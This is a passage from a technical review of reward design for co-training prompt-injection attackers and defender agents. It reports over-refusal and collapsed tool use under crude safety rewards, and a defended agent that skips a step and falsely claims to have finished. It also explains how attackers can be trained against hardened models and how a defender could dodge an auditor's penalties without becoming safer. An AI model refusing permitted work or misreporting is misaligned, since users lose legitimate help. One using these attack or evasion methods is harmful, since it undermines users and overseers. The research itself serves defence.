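Much of PAA's lead over ARGUS in the share of BLOCK actions caught comes from final messages, which make up 460 of the 1,140 BLOCK actions. ARGUS doesn't judge final messages, so Liu and colleagues counted each one as passed. On tool calls alone, with Claude Sonnet 5, the lead shrinks to 10 to 12 points. PAA keeps its advantage in false blocks, and that advantage is even larger on Claude Code.

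PAA's performance depends heavily on the auditor's model. Switching from Claude Sonnet 5 to GPT-5.5 more than tripled its false blocks on Claude Code and reduced the share of harmful actions it caught on Codex by 18 percentage points. PAA also did worse on code review, where it caught between 33% and 78% of harmful actions, depending on the agent and the auditor's model. In 58% of these misses, PAA misjudged whether a change was material. In another 35%, it didn't fully trace the effect to its source, typically because it failed to connect a final message with a compromised report from earlier in the run.

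Liu and colleagues also replayed the verdicts over the recorded runs. With Claude Sonnet 5, the first action PAA blocked was harmful in 87.5% of the attacked Claude Code runs and 88.7% of the attacked Codex runs. PAA would also have withheld at least one final result in 7.5% of ordinary Claude Code runs and 13.8% of ordinary Codex runs.

But in a recording, the agent never reacts to a block. A live agent might make the same payment with another tool, ask the user what to do, or abandon the task. The planted text would also still be in its context. Offline replay therefore can't show how many attacks PAA would have prevented or how many tasks the agent would have completed.

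### Using the labels as step rewards

Liu and colleagues designed PAA to block actions and didn't train an agent on its verdicts. Whether those verdicts are accurate enough for training depends partly on how common harmful actions are. They make up 37% of the benchmark but would be much rarer in the runs of a defender that already resists most attacks. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 boundary actions are harmful, and an auditor catches 86% of them with a false-block rate of 7%. It would correctly block about 17 actions and wrongly block about 69. If each block became a training penalty, about four in five penalties would fall on harmless actions.

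The labels become much more useful if the training software first checks whether the attacker reached its goal and audits only the runs where it did. In the benchmark's attacked runs, 71% of boundary actions are harmful, so with the same error rates, about 97% of the blocks would be correct. The outcome would already justify a penalty, and the auditor would divide it up. This check would miss a poisoned memory that causes harm only after the episode ends, so the software wouldn't audit that run.

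A labeller used in training can also use evidence that PAA doesn't get, including the planted text, the attacker's goal and a clean run. This should make its labels more accurate, but not perfect. The Judge that screened Liu and colleagues' attacks had all of this evidence, yet human reviewers rejected 29 of the 512 successes selected for their final review, or about 6%. Checking every label by hand would be impractical when training generates thousands of runs.

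Auditing a run can use more tokens than the run itself. PAA typically uses 64,000 to 71,000 tokens per action. The benchmark averages a little over three boundary actions per run, so auditing one run takes roughly 210,000 to 230,000 tokens, compared with the 131,000 that Zhang cites for an entire software-engineering run. Labelling all of the roughly 25 tool calls in a run would take at least 1.6 million. ROPE's check needs almost no computation once the rules are set, but its labels show only whether a value had an acceptable origin, not whether planted text caused the action.

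Accurate labels can also miss the turn that most needs correcting. In the invented hijacked run, the agent accepted a false claim at turn 6, added a payment to its plan at turn 22 and paid at turn 38. Only the payment is clearly a boundary action. The plan would count if the agent saved it to a persistent file, but repeating a claim in its working notes would not. A step reward based on these labels would therefore penalize turn 38, which did the least damage of the three. PAA looks for the message in which an agent adopted a claim. Developers could assign some of the penalty to that message, but this use is untested.

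An agent trained on the labels may learn to satisfy the labeller without becoming safer. PAA relies on visible statements to connect a decision to its source. The agent could learn to issue the same refund without stating a reason, leaving PAA less evidence for blocking it. The agent could also learn the labeller's systematic errors. In one Codex scenario, the user prohibited creating files but a loaded skill required it. With GPT-5.5, PAA blocked 86 of the 91 harmless actions involving this conflict. Penalizing these actions might teach the agent to follow the user's prohibition, but not to resist planted text.

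In co-training, the attacker would adapt to the labeller too. PAA can catch steering text disguised as data only if other visible evidence contradicts it, so an attacker would benefit from planting false claims that nothing in the record contradicts. The attacker could also write planted text to persuade the auditor directly, an attack that Liu and colleagues didn't measure.

Developers could test for this by repeating a sample of tasks several times without the planted text. If PAA blocked less often as training went on, but the attacked runs still contained unauthorized actions that the clean runs did not, the defender would probably have learned to avoid PAA's penalties without learning to resist the attacks.

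## Rewarding the attacker for partial and delayed success

In co-training, the defender can only practise against attacks that the attacker finds, and the attacker's reward shapes what it looks for. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used two published methods to train attackers directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Both methods had a 0% success rate on the AgentDyn benchmark. An attacker that first practised on a weaker model succeeded against Luna in 66.3% of single attempts. A defender training against one of the failed attackers would have blocked every attack and learned nothing about the weaknesses the better attacker found.

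*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes the same problem from the defender's side, though it co-trains chat models rather than agents. When both models started from scratch, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new attacks. Training against an attacker with 14 billion parameters produced a more robust defender than training against one with 7 billion.

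### Four ways to score an attack

Suppose a planted text leads the defender through four stages of a five-stage attack before the defender refuses the last. An outcome reward has the advantage of giving no credit for unfinished attacks, but with it the attacker learns nothing from this near miss.

Giving 0.2 for each completed stage would score the text at 0.8. The software has to recognize each stage, which is easy when the stage is a tool call and harder when the agent only has to believe something. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) use a two-stage version for some of their targets, which are chat applications at a bank. A message that the input filter blocks earns nothing, while one that gets past the filter and draws a reply can earn partial credit.

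A judge model can also give a graded score. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used a judge to score attacks from 1 to 10, with credit for partial progress, and compared its verdicts with AgentDojo's check of what the agent had done. The judge never missed a real success. However, only 52.3% of the attacks it counted as successful against a small Qwen model had actually worked, and only 29.4% of those against GPT-5. The attacker used the scores only to guide a search, but training on such scores would often reward failed attacks. The judge also saw only the agent's first response, which in a delayed attack would usually look harmless.

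The last option is to reward a text for making the target action more probable. If a text raises the probability of an unauthorized payment from 0.01% to 1%, the payment will still not occur in 92% of groups of eight runs ($0.99^8$), so the outcome reward will usually not reflect the improvement. A reward equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities would be about +4.6. Calculating it requires the defender's token probabilities, which developers have and outside attackers often don't. The reward also depends on when these probabilities are measured. Measuring them on the turn after the agent reads the text favours attacks that work immediately, because in a delayed attack the payment is not yet the next step.

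Researchers disagree about which words to measure. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) argue in *Learning to Inject* that making an agent more likely to agree doesn't make it more likely to call the right tool with the right details. But Hofer and colleagues found, on a reduced test set, that optimizing for a sentence of agreement worked better than optimizing for the exact tool call, which is long and easy to get slightly wrong.

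### How partial credit goes wrong

Suppose an attacker earns 0.2 for each of five stages it completes, and only the fifth does damage. An attacker that completes the first four stages in 90% of runs and none in the rest earns $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ on average without ever causing harm. One that completes all five stages in half its runs and none in the rest averages 0.5. Training would favour the attacker that never succeeds, and the defender would never have to practise refusing the harmful action.

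Developers could give smaller rewards for the early stages. If each of the first four earns $w$ and a complete attack earns an extra 1, the harmless attacker averages $3.6w$ and the successful one averages $2w + 0.5$, so the successful attacker earns more as long as $w$ is below about 0.31. But if it completed the attack in only 5% of runs, $w$ would have to be below about 0.015. Partial credit therefore has to be smallest when successes are rare, which is when extra feedback would help training most.

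GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose none of eight texts succeeds, but four pass the first stage and earn partial credit $w$. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both $w/2$, so those four texts get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether $w$ is 0.2 or 0.002. Until the first success, reducing the credit doesn't shrink the update.

This may explain a result in Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. They required their attacker, RL-Hammer, to put its text between special markers, and tried a separate bonus for doing so. Even when the bonus had a small weight, the attacker learned the format but its attacks rarely succeeded. They dropped the bonus and rewarded only attacks that both worked and had the correct format. CoER gives its attacker a similar bonus of 0.05, but starts from an attacker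 that has already imitated successful attacks, so it probably encounters fewer groups in which format is the only thing to learn.

Liu, Kemik and colleagues add 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing by it. If four of eight texts earn a bonus of 0.05, this shrinks the advantages from ±1 to ±0.2. A small bonus then has a small effect, although an attacker could still earn more from partial credit than from real attacks.

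### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of partial credit that doesn't change which behaviour is best. The developer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to each state $s$ of the run. Each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the extra rewards over a run from $s_0$ to $s_T$ add up to

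$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end of every run, the total depends only on where the run started. Nothing the attacker does can change it.

In the example, suppose the potential is 0.2 times the number of completed stages and returns to zero when the run ends. The attacker gains 0.2 at each of the first four stages. If it stops there, it loses 0.8 at the end and its total is 0. If it completes the fifth stage, it also loses the 0.8 but receives the outcome reward of 1.

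| Reward | Average for the attacker that stops at four stages | Average for the attacker that completes all five in half its runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per stage | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Outcome only | 0 | 0.50 |
| Outcome plus shaping | 0 | 0.50 |

Without the loss at the end, a run that stopped after four stages would keep its 0.8, and the original problem would return.

Shaping can still speed up learning because it changes when the rewards arrive. If an untrained critic predicts 0 everywhere and $\lambda = 0$ in the advantage formula from earlier, passing the first stage has an advantage of 0 with an outcome reward alone and +0.2 with shaping. The attacker therefore gets feedback before it has ever completed an attack. A badly chosen potential can slow learning, but it can't make a harmless attack the best one.

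This benefit depends on the training algorithm. GRPO scores each run as a whole, so the shaping terms cancel before the attacker can learn from them. Shaping also doesn't help an attacker that writes all its text before the run, because the later stages are the defender's actions and the attacker makes no decisions between them that could receive separate credit. Stage-by-stage shaping therefore suits attackers that write at several points in a run better, as in CoER and AgentLAB, but only if the algorithm scores each point separately.

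In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the proof to games. They showed that shaping doesn't change a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Developers can therefore shape the attacker's reward without creating a new equilibrium in which it collects stage credit and never attacks.

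The proof doesn't establish which equilibrium training will reach, or whether it will reach one. Devlin and Kudenko found in experiments that shaping changes how the players explore and can therefore change the strategies they end up with. Co-training might still settle on single-stage attacks. If the outcome reward is the same for immediate and delayed harm, shaping won't give the attacker a reason to prefer delay.

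### Experiments with attackers that rarely succeed

Three training methods are meant to help prompt injection attackers learn from rare successes. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) keep the outcome reward in *PISmith*, which is 1 if the attack works and 0 otherwise. They found that ordinary GRPO failed in two ways. The attacker overfitted to the few texts that had worked, so its attempts became nearly identical and it stopped finding new attacks. Even when its attempts stayed varied, the many failures outweighed the few successes in each update.

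PISmith adds a reward for variety when the attacker's output becomes too uniform, and increases it when successes are rare. It also multiplies the advantage of each successful text by a factor that is largest when successes are rarest, up to 5 in the researchers' example. A single success among eight texts ordinarily has an advantage of +2.65, which a factor of 5 would raise to about +13. These changes don't reward the attacker for harmless stages, but they can't help if it never succeeds.

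The main tests used question answering and other document tasks, not agents. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injection, single attempts succeeded 5% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 87% with PISmith. Removing PISmith's variety reward lowered the rate to 9%, and removing the extra weight on successes lowered it to 57%. On AgentDojo's multi-step agent tasks, PISmith succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 24% of single attempts. Training the attacker on a wider range of agent tasks raised this to 52%, so its training tasks mattered as well as its reward.

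RL-Hammer tries each attack text on an easy model and a robust one, and gives the attacker part of the reward if the text works on only one of them. Wen and colleagues tested it on InjecAgent, where the agent makes a single tool-use decision. An attacker trained only on the easy model succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-4o, while one trained on both models succeeded 98% of the time. An attacker that beats only the easy model still earns part of the reward every time, so the method works only if some of what it learns from that model carries over to the robust one.

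AutoInject, Chen and colleagues' method, adds a graded score to the outcome reward. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each new text with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective. Two failed texts can therefore earn different rewards. The weight on this score changes during training so that the score doesn't dominate once attacks begin to succeed. The attacker also earns a reward if the agent finishes the user's task, which favours attacks the user is less likely to notice.

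The comparison helped most on the harder target. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing it reduced the success rate from 36.6% to 25.0% against GPT-5-nano, but only from 97.7% to 95.1% against GPT-4.1-nano. These rates allow up to 260 trials to find a text for each pair of user task and attack goal, so they aren't comparable with PISmith's single attempts. The comparing model judges the texts without seeing what the agent did with them. For a delayed attack, it would have to predict how a text might affect an action dozens of turns later.

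Some work on conversations with a malicious user scores smaller parts of an attack. In *Automatic LLM Red Teaming*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) train a chat attacker with a harm score for individual tokens and a hierarchical policy that separates high-level decisions from the writing of each message. An attacker in a conversation chooses each message after seeing the last reply, so each message is a decision that can receive its own credit. Someone who plants three files before an agent starts work makes no such sequence of decisions, but the software can still divide credit among the files, for example by Shapley shares.

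### Lengthening attacks gradually

A curriculum gives the attacker easier problems first, so it succeeds often enough to learn. In *Climbing the Hill*, the attacker's tasks stay the same while the target gets harder to attack. Before each change of target, the researchers check whether the current attacker ever succeeds against the next target. If it doesn't, every reward will be zero and training will stall again.

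The attacker's success depended heavily on which models it trained against first. Starting with GPT-5-nano led to the 66.3% success rate against Luna, while starting with the weaker GPT-4o-mini led to 0.4%. Moving directly from GPT-5-nano to Terra gave a 0.9% success rate, but training against Luna in between raised it to 18.3%. The resulting attacker also succeeded in 21.4% of attempts against GPT-6-Luna, a model it had never trained against.

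*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to forbidden requests in chat. The attacker moves to the next version of the target once its latest group of attempts reaches a threshold average score from a judge. Liu, Kemik and colleagues instead vary the attacker's instructions, making them less specific as the attacker succeeds more often.

These curricula change the target or the goal, but the same principle could apply to the length of an attack, with training starting near the harmful action and working backwards. ClawTrojan already tests late steps from saved workspaces in which the earlier steps have succeeded. An attacker could practise its last stage from a similar workspace and, once it succeeded regularly, start one stage earlier.

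The table shows the potential benefit if each stage initially works 40% of the time, independently of the others. A group of eight runs is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. The last column assumes that the attacker raises each stage's success rate to 80% before training moves back to the preceding stage.

| Stages still to complete | Useful groups without earlier practice | Useful groups after practice on the later stages |
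|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 75% | 95% |
| 3 | 41% | 91% |
| 4 | 19% | 84% |
| 5 | 8% | 76% |

The attacker is rewarded only for causing the harm, so it has no incentive to stop at a harmless stage. But the saved states must be reachable in a real attack, or the attacker will practise endings it can never use. In co-training, the defender also learns to refuse the last stage while the attacker is working on the earlier ones, so the 80% rate won't last. Developers could hold the defender fixed while they lengthen the attack, or occasionally return to the later stages. *Learning to Attack and Defend* offers some indirect support for curricula in co-training, since attacks on its chat defender succeeded more often when the researchers removed the curriculum.

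A curriculum could lengthen the delay in a similar way. CoDeL already rewards delay, but its formula could encourage an attacker to add harmless steps that only use up turns. Developers could instead assign each group a minimum delay and count earlier harm as a failure. In a group that requires at least three turns, an attack that works 90% of the time after one turn would score 0, while one that works 30% of the time after four turns would score 0.3. The fast attack would still score 0.9 in groups with no minimum, so the defender would face both attacks. This scheme is untested and would need a reliable way to identify the first harmful action.

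If the harm comes in a later session, rewarding the attacker as soon as the agent saves a false claim to memory can give credit to texts that later fail. In the shopping scenario that Ma and colleagues tested, every text would have received the full reward, so the attacker would have had no incentive to improve the ones that failed.

### Checking that a win is valid

An attacker that earns more for longer or more widely distributed attacks has more ways to earn its reward without attacking properly. Liu, Kemik and colleagues studied a simple example in which the attacker had to write a given piece of personal information so that a detector would miss it. The attacker could also get past the detector by leaving the information out, so the training software gave no credit if it was missing.

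For planted text, the equivalent is GPT-Red's check that an outsider could have made the edit. In a distributed attack, the software would need to check every piece, because a single edit that no outsider could make might account for the attack's entire success. It should also check that the attack depends on more than one piece. An attacker rewarded for using three files could put the whole instruction in one and harmless text in the others. The removal test described earlier could catch this. If the attack works just as well without a file, that file may be padding or a backup copy, and the attacker shouldn't earn extra credit for it.

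The software also has to check that the attacker reached its assigned goal. Liu, Kemik and colleagues reviewed cases in which their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had given credit for a violation of the intended policy that never occurred. For an agent, checking the final state is more reliable when the goal is concrete, such as a payment of a given amount to a given account. The goal should also be something the agent is unlikely to do without the planted text, or the attacker will earn rewards for harm it didn't cause.

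Finally, some runs fail for technical reasons. Liu, Kemik and colleagues score an empty reply or an unreadable verdict as a failed attack, then remove it from the training update. A missing piece of personal information still earns 0, because that was the attacker's mistake. Long attacks need the same distinction. If a software fault keeps planted text from reaching the agent, the run should be left out of training. But if the attacker chose a page that the agent had little reason to open, the run should earn 0, because the attacker has to learn to choose better pages.

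## Rewarding the defender when harm is partial or comes late

The defender's reward has to account for both the user's task and any harm, and a single run can finish the task and also cause harm. In the refund case, the agent did the work the user wanted but also made a payment the user never authorized. The table scores the defender on five kinds of run, first with +1 for finishing the task and −1 for causing harm, then with the harm penalty raised to −2.

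| What the agent did | Harm at −1 | Harm at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task and ignored the attack | +1 | +1 |
| Took a preparatory step toward the harm, then stopped work | 0 | 0 |
| Finished the task and did the harm | 0 | −1 |
| Refused the task | 0 | 0 |
| Finished the task and attempted the harm, but the environment blocked it | +1 | +1 |

If harm scores −1, an agent that does both the task and the harm ties with one that refuses. Raising the penalty to −2 breaks that tie but leaves two other problems. The first is that an agent that tried to make the payment while the payment tool was down still gets full marks. Developers can fix this by counting the attempt as harm, as Liu and colleagues did in their labels, which lowers that agent's score to −1. The second problem is that an agent that stopped halfway scores the same as one that refused at once, even if it had already copied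 private data into a shared folder.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* that a single score per run often misranks early refusals and late aborts. In their system, MOSAIC, a judge model compares runs of the same task in pairs, and each run's reward is its number of wins. Suppose one of four runs ignores the attack, one refuses at once, one stops halfway and one does the harm. If each run beats those listed after it, they earn 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the two middle runs no longer tie. But the rewards are only relative, so if all four runs did harm, one could still earn 3 by beating the others.

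MOSAIC also adds an explicit safety check to the agent's loop. With it, the success rate of indirect injection attacks fell from 40% to 33% on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 28% to 39% on Phi-4. In another test, Phi-4's refusal rate on harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19% after training.

### When refusing earns more than trying

Suppose harm costs 2, attacks succeed 60% of the time, and the agent finishes every task it attempts. In an attacked run, attempting the task earns on average

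$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times (1 - 2) = -0.2$$

Refusing a task earns a reward of 0. Attempting it earns 1 on a clean run and an average of -0.2 on a run with an attack. If every training run contains an attack, the reward therefore favours an agent that refuses everything. If half the runs are clean, attempting every task averages $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.2) = +0.4$. With these rewards, attempting every task earns more than refusing as long as more than about 17% of runs are clean.

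An agent that ignored every attack would earn +1, so refusing is never the best policy. But refusing may be much easier to learn early in training, when most attacks succeed. Once every run in a group refuses, the runs all earn the same reward, so GRPO gets no learning signal from them.

Clean runs also don't stop the agent from refusing selectively. Suppose it refuses whenever a tool output contains text that looks like an instruction. If clean runs never contain such text, the agent earns 1 on the clean half and 0 on the attacked half, averaging +0.5, which is more than the +0.4 for attempting everything. If half of the clean runs contain genuine instructions that the agent needs to follow, its average drops to +0.25. Training therefore needs both ordinary clean runs and harmless runs that resemble attacks.

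Another option is to penalize refusal, as CoER does with its −0.2 reward for a safe but unfinished run. Under CoER's rewards, attempting and refusing would have the same expected reward at a 60% attack success rate, and attempting would have the higher one below that rate. But the penalty should depend on whether the agent had an alternative. *AgentBoundary* (2026) counts over-refusal only when a safe next action could still have led to finishing the task. It also measures over-refusal, unsafe behaviour and task success separately, so a gain in one can't offset a loss in another.

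In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) show that a crude safety reward can badly damage a model's tool use. They trained three models on 2,353 tool-use tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful and only 118 harmless. One of the rewards they tested gave credit on harmful tasks only if the agent refused and called no tools. Another was based on a guard model's classification of safe or unsafe. Under either reward, GLM-4.7-Flash's score on a tool-calling benchmark fell from 68.4% to 0%, and the collapse recurred when they repeated the training with two more random seeds.

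Loye and colleagues' own reward combines separate scores for tool choice, tool arguments, the final response and helpfulness. Trained with it, the same model scored 71.0% on tool calling, and its average risk score on four safety benchmarks fell from 37.1% to 28.2%. The two simpler rewards didn't cause a collapse on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, so collapse also depends on the model. The runs lasted at most four turns, and many of the risks came from sources other than planted text.

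OpenAI's training of GPT-5 Mini, described earlier, included tasks meant to prevent this. The tasks contain harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026, *IH-Challenge*). In one, the model holds a password that its instructions describe as not confidential. On tests of this kind, the share of correct responses rose from 79% to 100%. On a similar test built from another dataset, it fell from 91% to 90%. The training therefore taught the model not to refuse harmless requests in familiar cases, without making such refusals noticeably more common in unfamiliar ones.

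### Where to put the penalty

Suppose the agent in the invented hijacked run read a false claim in a tool response at turn 5. It adopted the claim at turn 6, planned a payment at turn 22 and made the payment at turn 38. Developers could attach a penalty to any of these turns, and the agent would learn something different from each.

Penalizing the agent for reading the claim penalizes its decision to call the tool, which it made before it saw the response. The agent would learn to open fewer files, even when it needs them.

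A penalty at turn 6 addresses the worst mistake in the run, which was accepting the bounced-refund claim without checking it against the payment record. Refunds do sometimes bounce, so the agent shouldn't learn to reject every such claim. If the penalty doesn't depend on whether the agent checked, it discourages the agent from using any new information in a tool response.

The first preparatory step comes before the damage and is easier to detect because it is usually a tool call or a change to a file. However, looking up a payee can prepare for either an unauthorized payment or a legitimate one, so the training software has to determine whether the step served the user's task.

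The payment is the easiest turn to identify, but penalizing only that turn may leave the agent willing to accept the next false claim. Penalizing only the harmful action can also teach the wrong lesson when the real mistake was skipping a check. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on software projects with malicious setup scripts. Two Claude 4.5 models ran such scripts without ever reading them first. A penalty for running a script might teach an agent to avoid setup scripts altogether instead of reading them first. The skipped check doesn't appear in the record, so developers would need a comparison run in which the agent read the script.

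Moving the whole penalty to an early turn removes the agent's incentive to stop later. If the agent loses 2 points at turn 6 and nothing afterward, it has no reason to stop before making the payment. Some of the penalty must therefore stay on the harmful act, or the agent must be able to recover the lost points by stopping.

### Distrust of useful content

Training against injection can make an agent reluctant to act on anything a tool output suggests. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless task in which the agent must change a password using a verification code it can retrieve with its tools. The original model retrieves the code and makes the change. A model trained against injection stops and asks the user for the code, although it was told to finish without further help. In another case, timesheets need validation before payroll can go through, according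 to a tool response, but a defended model skips the validation and claims to have finished.

The team measured the drawback on Gemma-4-12B. The table compares the team's method, RAISED, with SecAlign++, an existing method that trains a model to prefer responses that ignore planted instructions over responses that follow them.

| Training | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks finished | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: ordinary tasks finished | AgentDyn: attack success |
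|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

SecAlign++ lost 7 points of task success on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn, whose third-party content can include instructions that the agent should follow. A model that had learned to distrust tool outputs would show this pattern. But on a second model, Nemotron, SecAlign++ finished slightly more AgentDojo tasks than the original model and lost only about 3 points on AgentDyn. SecAlign++ doesn't penalize particular turns, so the comparison doesn't test where a penalty should go.

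Other training has avoided most of the loss in performance. *SecPO* (2026) combines adversarial training with a new objective, and its model performed about as well as the undefended one on nine benchmarks of tool calling, instruction following, science and maths. The most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3% of the time against it, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign.

### Showing the agent the right step

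Developers can also give the agent a correct step to learn from, so they don't have to decide how large a penalty should be. In RAISED, a frozen copy of the model first completes a task with no attack. The training software then inserts attack text into the recorded tool outputs. At each token, it pushes the probabilities of the model being trained toward those the frozen copy had without the attack text. Half of the training examples contain no attack text, and many tasks require the agent to follow genuine guidance from a tool, some of it worded like an attack.

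Like CoER's imitation stage, this kind of training has no final reward to divide among turns. In the refund case, it should correct the message in which the agent called the order unpaid, since the frozen copy probably wouldn't have written it.

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent using its own mistakes. The method inserts attacks into records of successful runs and samples three actions from the agent at each step. A stronger model then explains why the correct action is better than the agent's proposals, and the agent trains on both the explanation and the correct action. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 7.59% to 1.26% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.97% to 1.05% with Qwen3-8B.

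Both methods leave the agent undertrained against delayed attacks. The tool outputs in their training records contain planted text, but the agent's own earlier actions are always correct. The agent therefore practises resisting planted text at every turn but gets no practice at noticing at turn 22, for example, that it accepted a false claim at turn 6.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels individual steps by giving one run several endings. Its software generates a run with a known first unsafe action, keeps everything before that action and rewrites the rest. In one version the agent refuses, and in another it recognizes the risk and continues the task safely. The shared beginning makes it harder for a model to tell safe runs from unsafe ones by their topic or tools. The software also generates separate harmless runs that use the same tools.

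StepGuard is a 4-billion-parameter model trained to check tool calls before another agent executes them. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 89.7% without a guard. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but task completion also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%. With TS-Guard, an earlier step-level guard from *ToolSafe* (2026), the agent completed more AgentDyn tasks (70.0%), but more attacks succeeded (13.8%).

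After its initial training, StepGuard flagged too many safe cases, correctly classifying 91.1% of unsafe cases but only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues then gave more weight in training to whichever class had lower accuracy, and accuracy became 86.4% on unsafe cases and 78.4% on safe ones. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the rebalancing raised task success on AgentDyn from 60.0% to 66.7% and raised attack success by only 0.3 percentage points.

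StepGuard blocks actions but doesn't supply a reward for the agent. If developers used its verdicts as step rewards, its error rate of more than 20% on safe cases would produce many undeserved penalties. Developers would also have to score the two safe endings differently, because refusing leaves the user's task unfinished. Zheng and colleagues list long workflows and adaptive attackers among the conditions they didn't test.

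### Refusals that come only at the start

An agent that checks for danger only when it receives a task will miss a delayed attack. Ding and colleagues' benchmark OS-BLIND provides indirect evidence that this happens. It contains 300 computer tasks with harmless user instructions, where the danger lies in the environment or in the result of the work, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Claude 4.5 Opus refused a task, the refusal almost always came at the first step and extremely rarely after the fifth.

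Ding and colleagues' conclusion that the models' safety training takes effect early and rarely again doesn't follow from the timing of refusals alone. Agents would refuse at once if the danger was visible on the first screen, and they might not recognize the danger in the remaining tasks at any step.

Another of their experiments suggests that splitting a task into small steps can hide the danger. They took 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused at the first step and replaced each user instruction with a list of subtasks. The model then caused harm in 79.1% of the tasks, compared with 27.9% when they reran the original instructions.

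These are older models, and most of the tasks contain no planted instructions. Still, if the danger always appeared early in training runs, a defender would have little reason to keep checking. Varying when the planted text enters and how long the harm takes to follow would make later checks worthwhile. But more frequent checking can also block ordinary tasks. MirrorGuard, a defence that reviews an agent's reasoning at each step, refused more often at the second and third steps but also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

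### Credit for recovery

An agent that corrects a mistake should earn more reward than one that leaves it in place, but less than one that never made it. Suppose finishing the task earns 1, taking a preparatory step subtracts 0.3, and undoing that step adds 0.5. An agent that takes the step, undoes it and finishes the task gets 1.2, compared with 1 for a clean run, so training would encourage agents to make mistakes in order to undo them. If undoing the step adds 0.2 instead, the recovered run gets 0.9, which is less than a clean run but more than the 0.7 for a run that finishes the task without undoing the step.

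Developers could also base the amounts on risk. If accepting a false claim raises the chance of harm from 10% to 50%, and the penalty for harm is 2, the expected penalty rises by 0.8. The agent could lose 0.8 at that turn and get it back if it checks the payment record and drops the claim. This is potential-based shaping applied to the defender, and an agent can't gain reward by repeating the mistake and the correction.

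To estimate these chances, developers need to know what would have happened without the recovery. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares recovering with continuing to work from the same task state, and varies how many actions the agent takes before recovering. It studies outdated and missing observations, not attacks, but developers could use the same design to test whether dropping a false claim prevents a later payment.

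A score for the whole run can't reward recovery without also rewarding the mistake. Suppose one of eight runs recovers and scores 0.9, while the other seven do both the task and the harm and score −1. The mean is about −0.76, so the recovered run has an advantage of about +1.66 before any division by the standard deviation. GRPO applies that advantage to every turn, including the one where the agent accepted the claim. Rewarding only the recovery therefore requires separate scores for the mistake and the correction.

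A defender that resists most attacks will also have few mistakes to recover from, about 20 in 1,000 runs if it accepts a false claim in 2% of them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test called RogueHandoff that avoids this shortage by giving the agent an unsafe run already in progress, with only the instruction to continue. The agent has to stop before making a prohibited change. Developers could start some training runs from records of similar unsafe runs.

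Recovery after harm is harder to score. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats recovery as a choice of both a safe final state and a way to reach it. If an agent has accidentally infected a computer, it could disconnect the computer from the network and remove the malicious software, or erase the disk and reinstall everything. A reward based only on whether the computer ended up safe would be the same for both, even if erasing the disk destroyed the user's files. If the agent has sent private data to an attacker, no later action can fully restore the original state.

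### Harm after the episode

Extending the episode to cover a later session measures delayed harm directly but misses any harm that occurs after that session. If the second session is as long as the first, each run takes about twice as much compute.

Another method, which takes less compute, is to inspect the agent's memory and files when the run ends. The training software has a record of what the attacker planted, so it can search the changes for the attacker's claim without running the agent again. But it may miss a reworded claim or a change outside the places it inspects, such as a scheduled job on another service.

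Finding the claim also doesn't mean that harm will follow, as Ma and colleagues' shopping scenario showed. Penalizing every saved claim would punish even an agent that kept the claim in ZoneClaw's low-trust storage, and could discourage agents from keeping useful notes.

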